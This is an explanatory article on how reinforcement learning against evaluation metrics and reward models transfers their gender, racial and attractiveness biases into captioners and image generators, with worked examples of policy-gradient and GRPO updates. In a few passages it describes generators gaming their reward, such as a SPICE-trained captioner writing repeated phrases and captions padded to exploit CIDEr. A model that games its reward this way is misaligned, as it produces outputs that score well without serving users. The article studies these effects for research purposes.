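# Reinforcement learning against a biased reward: how training on an evaluation metric carries the metric's biases into a generator's outputs

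## Training a generator to imitate and training it to score well

Programs that caption images, translate text, draw pictures or answer questions in a chat usually learn in two stages. The program first learns to imitate examples that people made. Developers then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the program produces its own outputs, an automatic procedure scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. The procedure is often an evaluation metric that researchers first designed to compare finished systems. Such metrics have faults, and if one gives higher scores to some kind of output for reasons unrelated to quality, training on it can lead the program to produce more of that kind.

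*Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) pairs a photograph of a woman reading with two captions, "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading". CLIPScore, a common metric for captions, gives the correct caption 0.72 and the wrong one 0.75. For someone using CLIPScore to rank captioning systems, this is one misjudged picture among thousands, but a captioner trained with CLIPScore as its reward gets a higher reward on this picture for calling the woman a man.

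### Generators, references and metrics

A generator is a model that produces text or images. A text generator produces one word at a time. Given an input and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the words in it. A reference is a text that a person wrote for the same input. COCO, the standard collection of captioned photographs, has about five references per image. A metric assigns a number to an output by comparing it with the references, the input or both.

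Researchers use automatic metrics because human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) counted 71 such metrics in 314 captioning papers, though most of the papers relied on the same five.

Four of those five are n-gram metrics, which count word sequences that the output shares with the references. BLEU, from machine translation, measures the share of the output's sequences of one to four words that also occur in a reference. It limits credit for repetition, so "The The The" gets credit for only one "The" if no reference has more than one. It also penalises outputs that are too short.

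Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a metric of this family for captions. CIDEr also uses sequences of one to four words, but weights each by how informative it is. The weight grows with the logarithm of the number of images divided by the number whose references contain the sequence. A sequence that occurs in the references of every image gets zero weight, while one that occurs for a single image in a hundred gets a factor of about 4.6. CIDEr then measures how closely the output's weighted sequences match those of each reference, and averages over the references and the four lengths. A caption scores well if it uses informative phrases that several people used for the same image.

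Vedantam and his co-authors expected that someone would optimise a captioner for CIDEr and get bad sentences with good scores. They had noticed that basic CIDEr sometimes rewards long captions that repeat a few safe words. Their variant, CIDEr-D, penalises captions whose length differs from the references' and gives no credit for extra repetitions. Captioners described as trained on CIDEr are often trained on CIDEr-D.

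A learned metric replaces the counting with a trained neural network. CLIPScore, from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, uses CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million image and caption pairs from the web. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers (a vector) and a caption into another, and its training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is

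$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

where $c$ is the caption's vector, $v$ is the image's vector, and $\cos(c, v)$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum sets a floor at zero. The factor 2.5 is cosmetic: Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 in practice and wanted to stretch them to a range of 0 to 1. Dividing by it shows how close the two captions of the reading woman are for CLIP, with cosines of 0.288 and 0.300.

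That formula uses no reference captions. This is CLIPScore's main attraction, since references cost money and never cover all the good ways to describe a picture, but it also removes a safeguard against bias. In another example from Qiu and colleagues, the reference reads "a photo of a woman who is a doctor", and CIDEr gives 0.61 to the caption with "woman" and 0.33 to the same caption with "man", because it counts word matches and the reference contains the right word. CLIPScore has no such word to match, so its score depends on what CLIP learned from the web about women, men and reading.

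Reward models are another kind of learned metric, trained on people's choices. Annotators see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, and the network learns to give the chosen output the higher score. CLIP learned which captions accompany which images, but its training data included no judgments of which captions are good.

Metrics are usually tested by their agreement with human judges, and learned metrics do better on this test than n-gram metrics. Hessel and colleagues measured rank correlation with expert grades on Flickr8K-Expert, a set of captions graded from 1 to 4. The correlation was 51.2 for CLIPScore, 43.9 for CIDEr and 30.8 for BLEU-4, where 100 is perfect agreement. Berger and colleagues ran a harder test, pairing machine-written captions with versions that people had corrected. CLIPScore ranked the corrected caption higher in 80.8% of pairs and CIDEr in 54.3%,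 close to the 50% expected by chance.

Researchers had good reason to move to learned metrics, but at an agreement rate of 80.8%, the metric still misjudges about a fifth of the pairs. The rate doesn't measure whether those mistakes are scattered or lean in one direction. This matters because training averages over many pictures, which tends to cancel out scattered mistakes but lets mistakes in the same direction add up.

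### The two objectives

Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ an output, such as a caption. Write $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the generator gives to $y$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. Maximum likelihood training (MLE) looks for the parameters that maximise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{t=1}^{T_s} \log P_\theta\big(y^{(s)}_t \mid x^{(s)},\, y^{(s)}_{<t}\big)$$

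Here $S$ is the number of training examples, $x^{(s)}$ is the input of example $s$, $y^{(s)}$ is its human-written reference, $T_s$ is the reference's length in words, $y^{(s)}_t$ is the reference's $t$-th word, and $y^{(s)}_{<t}$ is all the words before it. The sum measures imitation, since it goes up when the generator gives more probability to the word that the human writer used next.

Reinforcement learning maximises a different quantity:

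$$J(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{(s)})}\big[\, r(y, x^{(s)}) \,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over outputs $y$ that the generator samples for the input $x^{(s)}$, and $r$ is the reward, such as the metric's score. Many papers minimise the negative of this quantity, which is equivalent. Training still uses the references if the reward is CIDEr, which compares outputs with them, but not if it is CLIPScore.

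*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the objective with a toy case. A sentence has three candidate translations, with rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A generator that produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises the expected reward to 0.83, and it is highest when the best-scoring candidate has all the probability. Minimum risk training is a form of RL that samples a set of candidates for each input and shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones.

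To apply the same arithmetic to the reading woman, suppose a captioner can produce only the two captions and gives the wrong one probability $p$. Its expected CLIPScore is $0.72 + 0.03p$, which is highest at $p = 1$, where the captioner always writes "man". MLE on references that use "woman" has its optimum at $p = 0$. A real captioner may not reach either optimum, because fine-tuning is short and starts from a model with firm habits, and CLIPScore's slope of 0.03 is shallow. But a captioner that learns to write "man" here is increasing its expected score, so more training or a better optimiser would make the error more frequent.

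### Why reinforcement learning came in, and what it did

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two weaknesses of MLE. The first is that the generator always continues human-written text during training but continues its own output in use. Once it makes a mistake, it has to continue text of a kind it never saw in training, so mistakes accumulate. They called this exposure bias, which is a bias of the training procedure and unrelated to the biases of metrics. The second weakness is that MLE rewards the generator for predicting the right next word, whereas researchers judge it by a metric on the whole output.

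The obvious remedy for the mismatch is to train on the metric directly, but ordinary neural network training requires calculating how the score would change if the parameters changed slightly. A count of matching word sequences has no such slope, because it jumps when a word changes and is flat otherwise. RL needs only the score of each sampled output, which it uses to adjust the output probabilities, and these do vary smoothly with the parameters. Because RL trains on the generator's own samples, it also addresses exposure bias.

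Developers still train a generator with MLE before applying RL, because an untrained generator would almost never sample a sentence worth rewarding. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sequences. The model trained with MLE is called the base model. RL starts from whatever the base model has learned from its references, including stereotypes about who cooks and who mines coal.

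The method did what its inventors wanted. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, took a captioner from MLE training and fine-tuned it in turn on each of four n-gram metrics. They then scored every version on all four:

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| RL on CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
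| RL on BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| RL on ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| RL on METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

In every column, the captioner trained on that metric has the best score. RL on CIDEr also raised the other three scores, which is why CIDEr became the usual choice. RL on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by 10.4, and BLEU and ROUGE-L fell as well. A gain on the training metric is good evidence that the optimisation worked, but rather weak evidence that the captions improved. Testing whether the captions improved requires a held-out metric (one not used in training) or human judges.

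In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) asked human judges to evaluate captions. The judges found 38% of the captions from an MLE-trained model acceptable, against 87% of captions by people, and they clearly preferred the captions of two RL-trained models to those of the MLE model. So RL on a metric can produce captions that people like better, though both of those models trained on a mixture of metrics. SPICE checks whether a caption mentions the same objects, attributes and relations as the references and ignores style, and it agreed with human ratings better than the older metrics did. But a captioner trained on SPICE alone wrote long strings of repeated phrases, such as "on a street with a bus on the street" for a picture of a fire truck.

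This failure led Liu and colleagues to distinguish two requirements for a good metric. Captions that people consider good should score high, and captions that score high should be ones that people consider good. SPICE met only the first. Correlation studies mostly test metrics on outputs that were not produced to score well on them; in Flickr8K-Expert, for example, people wrote all the captions. A generator in RL training samples widely and moves towards whatever scores well, so it can end up producing outputs of a kind that no correlation study covered.

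Since then, the main change has been in the rewards. Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE in 2015. A month later, Shen and colleagues brought minimum risk training over from older statistical translation systems, and the year after, Rennie and colleagues made CIDEr the standard reward for captioning. Learned metrics followed after they had worked well in evaluation. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trains a captioner on CLIPScore, on the grounds that references tend to mention only the most prominent objects, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) trains translators on several metrics, including BLEURT, a learned metric for text. Chat models and image generators now commonly train on reward models. The older rewards are still in use. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) treats RL on CIDEr as the method to improve on, and *TensorBLEU*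 (2025) offers a faster way to compute BLEU during training, because the calculation had been slow enough to deter researchers from using it as a reward.

### Three claims about bias

Here, metric bias means a metric's systematic tendency to give higher scores to outputs with some feature that does not make them better. The feature may be social, such as the word "man" in captions of people at certain jobs, or it may be length, a stock phrase or agreement with the user. A single scoring error, such as one on a photograph of a woman reading, cannot establish metric bias, since a metric that errs at random will also make such errors.

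Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between different claims. Qiu and colleagues speak of biases that RL will "propagate", "reinforce" or "amplify", and they once suggest that RL might reinforce both the metric's bias and the captioner's. RL cannot reinforce the metric's bias in their experiment, because training changes the captioner but not CLIPScore. The other uses of these words cover three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

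One claim is that the metric is biased. Researchers can test this without a generator by scoring many pairs of outputs that differ only in the feature and checking whether the metric's errors tend to go in the same direction.

Another claim is that training transfers the metric's bias to the model. Testing this requires comparing a generator before and after RL, but that comparison is not sufficient by itself, because RL also changes a generator in ways unrelated to the metric's bias. For instance, it tends to make the generator more certain. For an odd picture of a boat propped against a building, Rennie and colleagues report that the words of the top caption had an average log-probability of −1.23 after MLE and −0.19 after RL on CIDEr, or roughly 0.29 and 0.82 per word. A captioner that writes "man" for 60% of unclear figures might write it more often after becoming more certain, even if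 the reward favored neither "man" nor "woman". To attribute the change to the metric, one has to train the same base model for the same time on a reward without the bias and compare the results.

Training can transfer a metric's bias to a model without making the model more biased overall. If a base model too often calls female dentists men, and the metric scores the word "woman" slightly too high for dentists, RL would pass the metric's bias on to the model, but the model's errors would at first decrease. The model's bias grows only if the metric is biased in the same direction as the model, or if RL pushes the model past the correct answer into the opposite bias.

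Before any RL, FIBER, the strong captioner that Qiu and colleagues studied, already got the gender wrong in 6.3% of its captions on their picture collection. A higher rate after training on CLIPScore would support the claim that the bias grows, at least for errors overall. To attribute the increase to CLIPScore, one would also want to know the same captioner's error rate after training on CIDEr.

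## How a metric comes to favour some outputs, and how that is measured

Showing that a metric is biased is easier than finding the source of the bias. A learned metric can acquire bias from its network's pretraining data, from the human judgments it learned to predict, or from the way it computes the score.

### Where a bias comes from

CLIP also learned from its web captions who tends to appear with which words. OpenAI, which built CLIP, never released the training data, but other researchers have trained open versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to label nearly 200 million people in those images by perceived gender. Men, for example, appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the images would suggest.

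Girrbach and colleagues then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions containing it whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They also measured CLIP's association as the average cosine between the word and pictures of women minus the average for pictures of men. A straight line that predicts CLIP's association from the share of women accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures they used. CLIP starts training from random numbers, so its associations must come from the data somehow, and the fit suggests that co-occurrence explains most of the gender associations. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

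Reward models for text inherit something similar from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the scores that reward models give to every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, differed systematically in the values their top-scoring replies expressed. The difference could have come from the annotators, but it remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on both families with the same source and amount of preference data.

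A metric also reflects the judgments of the people who rated its training data. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor scores how good a picture looks, and developers have used it to choose training images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that images whose captions mention women were more likely to reach a common cut-off of 6.5, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. According to Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, they also concluded that the predictor mainly measures photographic realism, and attributed this to training pictures that were mostly photographs, rated largely by English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. The result for women is harder to explain, because pictures of women on the web may differ from pictures of men in lighting, pose or retouching,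 and comparing whole collections can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of gender.

Pairs of outputs that differ in a single word avoid this problem. Sun, He and colleagues (2022), in *BERTScore is Unfair*, built such pairs for metrics that compare a text with a reference. One reference is "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", and the two candidates replace the second "the nurse" with "she" or "he". The reference does not specify the nurse's gender, so a fair metric would score the candidates equally. BERTScore, which uses a language model to match each candidate word to similar words in the reference, gives "she" 72.5 out of 100 and "he" 53.4. Over 396 such pairs, the average gap was between 7 and 21 points for five learned metrics and below 1.3 for five n-gram metrics.

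Sun and colleagues also swapped the language models inside the metrics for smaller and larger ones. Averaged over gender and five other attributes, including race, religion and age, the gaps depended more on how a metric computes its score than on which language model it uses. BLEURT, which learns to predict human ratings, had the largest gaps. Metrics that calculate how probable one sentence is given the other had smaller ones. MoverScore, another matching metric, had a gap because it matched "she" to "nurse" and "he" to "the".

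Sun and colleagues averaged the absolute size of each gap, so a metric that reacted to pronouns erratically, with no lean towards the stereotype, would also get a high average. These averages therefore measure how sensitive a metric is to gendered words. Showing that the metric is biased also requires the direction of the gaps.

*Watching the Watchers* (2024) tested translation metrics that work without a reference on English sentences that leave someone's gender open. Most of the metrics scored translations with masculine forms significantly higher than those with feminine forms. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, which is hard to defend when the source is neutral. In two families of metrics, the preference for masculine forms grew with model size, so developers can't count on larger metrics to be fairer.

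### The paired test on photographs

A photograph allows a stricter test, because one of the two words is wrong for it. For this test, Qiu and colleagues built PAO-EvalBias, a dataset of 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. They took lists of concepts from earlier work and searched the web for each concept and gender, using captions such as "a woman who is a dentist". They added pictures from two existing collections, and annotators removed duplicates and pictures that did not fit the caption.

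Every image comes with three sentences from a template. For a female dentist, the right caption is "a woman who is a dentist", the wrong one is "a man who is a dentist", and the reference is "a photo of a woman who is a dentist". The metric scores both captions, and Qiu and colleagues count how often the right one wins:

$$\text{Acc}_{G,C} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,S(c_i^{\text{right}}) > S(c_i^{\text{wrong}})\,\big]$$

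Here $G$ is a gender, $C$ is a concept, $N$ is the number of images for that gender and concept, and $S$ is the metric's score. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the correct caption scores higher and 0 otherwise.

The test for bias compares the metric's accuracy on women with its accuracy on men, because low accuracy alone would only show that the metric is bad at recognising gender. If CLIPScore favours the word "man" for chefs, it will get most male chefs right and many female chefs wrong. For one female chef in the dataset, it gave the right caption 0.611 and the wrong one 0.629. Qiu and colleagues call a concept man-biased if accuracy is significantly higher on men and woman-biased if it is significantly higher on women. They judge significance at the 5% level by resampling the images many times.

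CLIPScore was biased on 54.86% of the concepts: 51.76% of professions, 61.54% of activities and 51.28% of objects. An unbiased metric would fail the test on about 5% of concepts by chance, so chance doesn't explain the result. Some concepts had far more pictures of one gender than the other (40 female mechanics and 620 male ones, for example), but leaving out the most uneven concepts only lowered the figure to 50.86%. The percentage is a share of concepts, so it doesn't mean that CLIPScore misjudges half of all captions. A concept with a modest difference in accuracy also counts as much as one with a huge difference.

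Many of the biased concepts follow stereotypes. Miner, plumber, engineer and basketball are man-biased, while secretary, hairdresser, necklace and makeup are woman-biased. But soldier, surgeon, judge, gun and cigar are also woman-biased, and waiter, hugging and perfume are man-biased. Qiu and colleagues list about twice as many woman-biased concepts as man-biased ones. One possible reason is that people caption a picture of a male surgeon simply as "a surgeon", so CLIP's training data seldom pairs the word "man" with such pictures. The dataset can't be used to test this. Because CLIPScore favours "man" for some concepts and "woman" for others, these biases can partly cancel out in the overall error rate of the captioner that Qiu and colleagues went on to train on it.

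Neither list contains "reading", so CLIPScore made its error on the woman reading in an activity for which Qiu and colleagues found no significant bias. The same is true of its error on an image of a male nurse in their appendix, where it gives the correct caption 0.670 and the incorrect one 0.712.

### Why the n-gram metrics scored 0%

The n-gram metrics in the test, including BLEU-4 and CIDEr, were biased on 0% of the concepts. The templates guarantee this result. These metrics count matches with the reference, which here always contains the right gender word, so the right caption always scores higher and accuracy is 100% for both genders.

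The sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr also came out at 0%, for the same reason. For the female chef, CIDEr gives the right caption 7.0 and the wrong one 2.7, and this gap of 4.3 far outweighs CLIPScore's gap of 0.02 in the other direction.

Human annotators follow no such template. They may write "a person in a white coat" or "a doctor", and then neither "man" nor "woman" in a caption matches the reference. CIDEr can still score the two words differently, because unmatched words lower the score more if they are rare, and so weighted more heavily. If "woman" is rarer than "man" across all the references, a caption with "woman" will score slightly lower against a gender-neutral reference than the same caption with "man", whoever is in the picture. Annotators can also guess a person's gender wrongly, and CIDEr then gives higher scores to captions that repeat the guess.

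So the 0% does not show that CIDEr is unbiased with human-written references. When Sun and colleagues tested n-gram metrics with neutral references, they found small but nonzero gender gaps. The gaps were larger for age and socioeconomic status, because swapping the words that express those attributes changed more of the sentence.

### Reward models and matched pictures

An image generator turns a text prompt into a picture, so an audit has to hold the prompt fixed and vary the person in the picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for five widely used scores. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are reward models for generated pictures, while CLIP and VQAScore measure how well a picture fits its prompt. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the text.

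The pictures came from three datasets made up of matched sets. Within each set, race or gender varies while the rest stays as similar as possible. CausalFace contains faces, and SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in occupations and other settings. The prompts were "A photo of a/an {occupation}" or "A photo of a {value} person", where {value} was an adjective such as "friendly" or "dishonest".

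For every combination of score, dataset and prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{race} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{gender} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

The score $s$ is scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that results for different reward models are comparable. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the average score for women minus the average for men. This is a score gap, the average difference in score between outputs with a feature and outputs without it. The coefficient $\beta_1$ does the same for race, $\beta_3$ captures combinations such as Black women, and $\epsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain. If a reward model measured only quality, and the pictures were equally good, all three coefficients would be close to zero.

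On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. Abdel Magid and colleagues plotted $\beta_2$ against the share of women in each occupation, using figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Female faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly women do, and male faces for jobs that mostly men do. However, male faces still scored higher in a substantial number of occupations with a female majority, and the reverse did not happen in occupations with a male majority.

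A photo of a man can satisfy a prompt for a nurse as well as a photo of a woman can, so gender shouldn't affect the reward model's score, even though a nurse is more likely to be a woman. Using such frequencies would be reasonable if the model were meant to guess someone's occupation from a face. The CausalFace pictures also contain no uniform or workplace, so the face is almost the only evidence of occupation. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where the setting gives more information. The tests on bare faces may therefore overstate how much gender matters in the pictures that a generator usually produces.

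Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the racial groups within each matched set, which can reveal a consistent order even when the scores are close. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest for both positive and negative prompts, so the order can't come from an association between white people and good qualities. VQAScore ranked white people highest for positive prompts but significantly lower for negative ones, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate particular groups with particular words. The order under HPS and ImageReward is more worrying for training because it pushes the generator in the same direction whatever the user asks for. When the same researchers optimised pictures for these two scores, most non-white people in them came out looking white.

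### From annotators' taste to a reward model's scores

None of this shows where the reward models got their preferences. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) traced one preference, for attractive faces, to how people judge pictures.

In their study, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards everyone rated each face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity on a scale from 0 to 100. The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. Since both showed real people, neither could have the malformed eyes or teeth that give away a generated face.

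Participants tended to rank the photograph they found more attractive higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The fidelity result is the evidence of bias, because an attractive face doesn't make a photograph sharper or more realistic, whereas under the aesthetic instruction participants were asked for their taste. The effect was significantly stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so the wording of a question changes how much of this preference gets into the data.

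A simulation by Mannering and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect's size, which p-values don't measure. They used the participants' rankings to simulate contests between generated and real faces, and scored them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess and many AI leaderboards. When the generated faces were much more attractive (68 against 34 on the rating scale), they finished about 117 points ahead under the fidelity instruction, equivalent to winning roughly two contests in three. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive (64 against 54), the two sides finished level. Mannering and colleagues chose these match-ups to bring out the effect, so the results don't show how inaccurate existing leaderboards are. Another limitation is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so placing a face first may have made it seem more attractive.

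To see whether reward models share the preference, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photographs and used an image-editing network to change one attribute at a time. They covered 40 attributes, including hair colour, age, makeup and "attractive", which is a label in the dataset. They made four edits of random strength per attribute and photograph, producing 16,000 pictures. They then ran each scorer on the pictures with the prompt "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between edit strength and score.

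| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Blond hair | 0.37 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup | −0.33 |

The top five scorers in the table learned from people's choices or rankings, and "attractive" comes first for four of them. In MPS it is tied with "pointy nose". For ImageReward the correlation with "attractive" is only 0.30. ImageReward's annotators were told to judge the picture's fit to the text, fidelity and harmlessness, while PickScore's were told to click on the picture they personally preferred. This fits the study's finding about wording, though the two reward models also differ in many other ways.

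Mannering and colleagues included CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics as controls that had not learned from human preferences. That description is doubtful for LAION-Aesthetics, which learned from people's ratings of pictures. CLIP is the better control because several of the reward models are versions of CLIP with further training on human choices. Attractiveness of faces is not among CLIP's strongest correlations but is the strongest after that training, so the human choices are the likely source of the preference. However, those choices may reflect drawing quality as well as taste. If the more attractive faces in the training pictures were also better drawn, a reward model could learn to treat attractiveness as a sign of quality.

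Editing can introduce flaws, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. They chose it because, unlike most of the others, it had real photographs in its training data. Its scores correlated with human beauty ratings at 0.35, which is weaker than in the editing test but still clear. In a regression that started with all 40 attributes and dropped the less useful ones step by step, "attractive" was the last one dropped.

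### What an audit of scores cannot settle

These audits all assume that the pictures in a matched set differ only in the feature of interest, but they never quite do. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their sets also vary in earrings, facial hair and background details. To show how misleading such differences can be, Xu lightened or darkened only the skin pixels in each picture. On 54 generated pictures, LAION-Aesthetics gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. On 210 real photographs it gave slightly higher scores to lighter skin, with an effect less than a sixth as large. For the real photographs, it mattered more that changing the skin in either direction lowered the score. The same change of lightness outside the skin lowered the score by about as much, so the drop came mostly from altering the photograph.

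A general penalty for edited pictures can't explain the correlations with "attractive", because the edits there went in both directions and such a penalty would cancel out. Image quality is more likely to confound the results from Abdel Magid and colleagues' matched sets, which consist largely of generated pictures. If the generator drew some groups less well than others, a reward model could rank those groups lower on quality alone. Xu adds that skin lightness is not the same as race, which also involves hair and facial features, and that the study neither confirms nor refutes the racial rankings.

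The results for occupations are more reliable. In CausalFace, the same faces were scored for every occupation, so a flaw in the pictures of women would lower their scores for both nurse and handyman. It is unlikely to explain why women score higher for one and lower for the other. A similar flaw in the pictures of other racial groups could, however, explain why white people rank highest whatever the prompt.

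Even a perfectly measured score gap isn't enough to predict how much a generator's outputs will change. On Xu's real photographs, HPSv2 favoured lighter skin by about 0.002 points, which Xu considers negligible, and LAION-Aesthetics favoured it by 0.032. But when Xu used each scorer to select the best of four candidate pictures, HPSv2's selections had measurably lighter skin than random ones, while those of LAION-Aesthetics did not. Part of the explanation may be that HPS scores lie close together. When Mannering and colleagues scored 5,000 faces from one generator with HPSv2.1, the standard deviation was only 0.009, and a gap of 0.002 is not trivial relative to that spread.

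## How training turns a small score gap into a large change in outputs

The CLIPScores of the two captions of the reading woman differ by only 0.03. The effect of a gap that small on a captioner depends on the rule that turns scores into parameter changes, and on how long and how hard developers train. Imaginary captioners with two or five possible captions can show most of what happens.

### One update

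RL changes a generator in small steps, and the common methods all build on one rule, the policy gradient. For a single input $x$ it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(y) - B)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the direction to move the parameters so that the output $y$ becomes more probable. The difference $r(y) - B$, called the advantage of that output, scales the move and reverses it when the advantage is negative.

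The rule follows from the definition of expected reward, which is the sum over all outputs of each output's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. Sampling draws outputs in proportion to their probability, so a few sampled outputs and their scores are enough to estimate the slope of the expected reward.

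$B$ is a baseline, which can be anything that doesn't depend on the sampled output. It makes single updates much less noisy but leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities add up to 1 and their slopes therefore add up to 0. Without a baseline, a caption with "woman" (0.72) and one with "man" (0.75) both have positive advantages. Each becomes more probable whenever the captioner samples it, and the bias only gives the update for "man" 4% more weight. A baseline near 0.72 removes what the two scores have in common, so if the captions are otherwise equally good, only the bias remains in the signal.

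In the self-critical method of Rennie and colleagues, the baseline $B$ is the score of the caption that the captioner would produce in use, when it picks the most probable word at each step. With this baseline, every update that has any effect favours "man". If the captioner's usual caption says "woman", a sampled caption with "woman" has an advantage of zero and changes nothing, while one with "man" has an advantage of 0.03 and becomes more probable. If the usual caption already says "man", a sampled caption with "woman" has an advantage of −0.03 and becomes less probable.

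The size of the push also depends on the word's current probability. A captioner computes a number for each word in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. When it samples a word, the update raises that word's number in proportion to the advantage times one minus the word's probability. If the advantage is 0.03 and "man" has a probability of 6.3%, the push is 0.03 × 0.937, or about 0.028. But the captioner samples "man" only 6.3% of the time, so the average push is about 0.0018. An error that the base model rarely makes therefore grows slowly at first.

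Minimum risk training works with a set of candidates. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 translations per sentence, removed duplicates and added the human reference. They then rescaled the probabilities within the set $S$:

$$Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the candidates that are already probable. Training raises the average reward under $Q$, and this average also serves as the baseline in the gradient. Training raises or lowers a candidate's probability depending on whether it scores above or below this baseline. This includes the human reference, so the human-written text becomes less probable if the metric scores it below the average.

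### What happens when the rule divides by the spread

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for image generators, also compares outputs for the same input. It samples a group of $G$ outputs and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ measures how many standard deviations output $i$'s reward lies above its group's average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is the important difference between GRPO and the other methods. GRPO also limits how much one update can change an output's probability, and usually adds a KL penalty.

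Suppose a captioner samples five equally likely captions for a picture of a woman. Three say "woman" and score 0.72, and two say "man" and score 0.75. The mean is 0.732 and the standard deviation is about 0.0147.

| Captions | Score | Score minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with "woman" | 0.72 | −0.012 | −0.82 |
| Two with "man" | 0.75 | +0.018 | +1.22 |

Minimum risk training would use the advantages in the third column, which are as small as the gap. GRPO uses those in the last column, which are about 68 times larger. When only two scores occur in a group, the normalised advantages depend only on how many outputs have each score, so a gap of 0.0003 would give the same −0.82 and +1.22. Normalisation therefore removes the partial protection that a small gap offers under the older rules.

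*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with four pictures. CLIPScores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 produce exactly the same advantages as 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, though differences of 0.001 may well be noise. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage" and shows that, leaving aside the limits and the penalty, the size of the update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation. It also reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores to pictures made from the same prompt, so small standard deviations are common.

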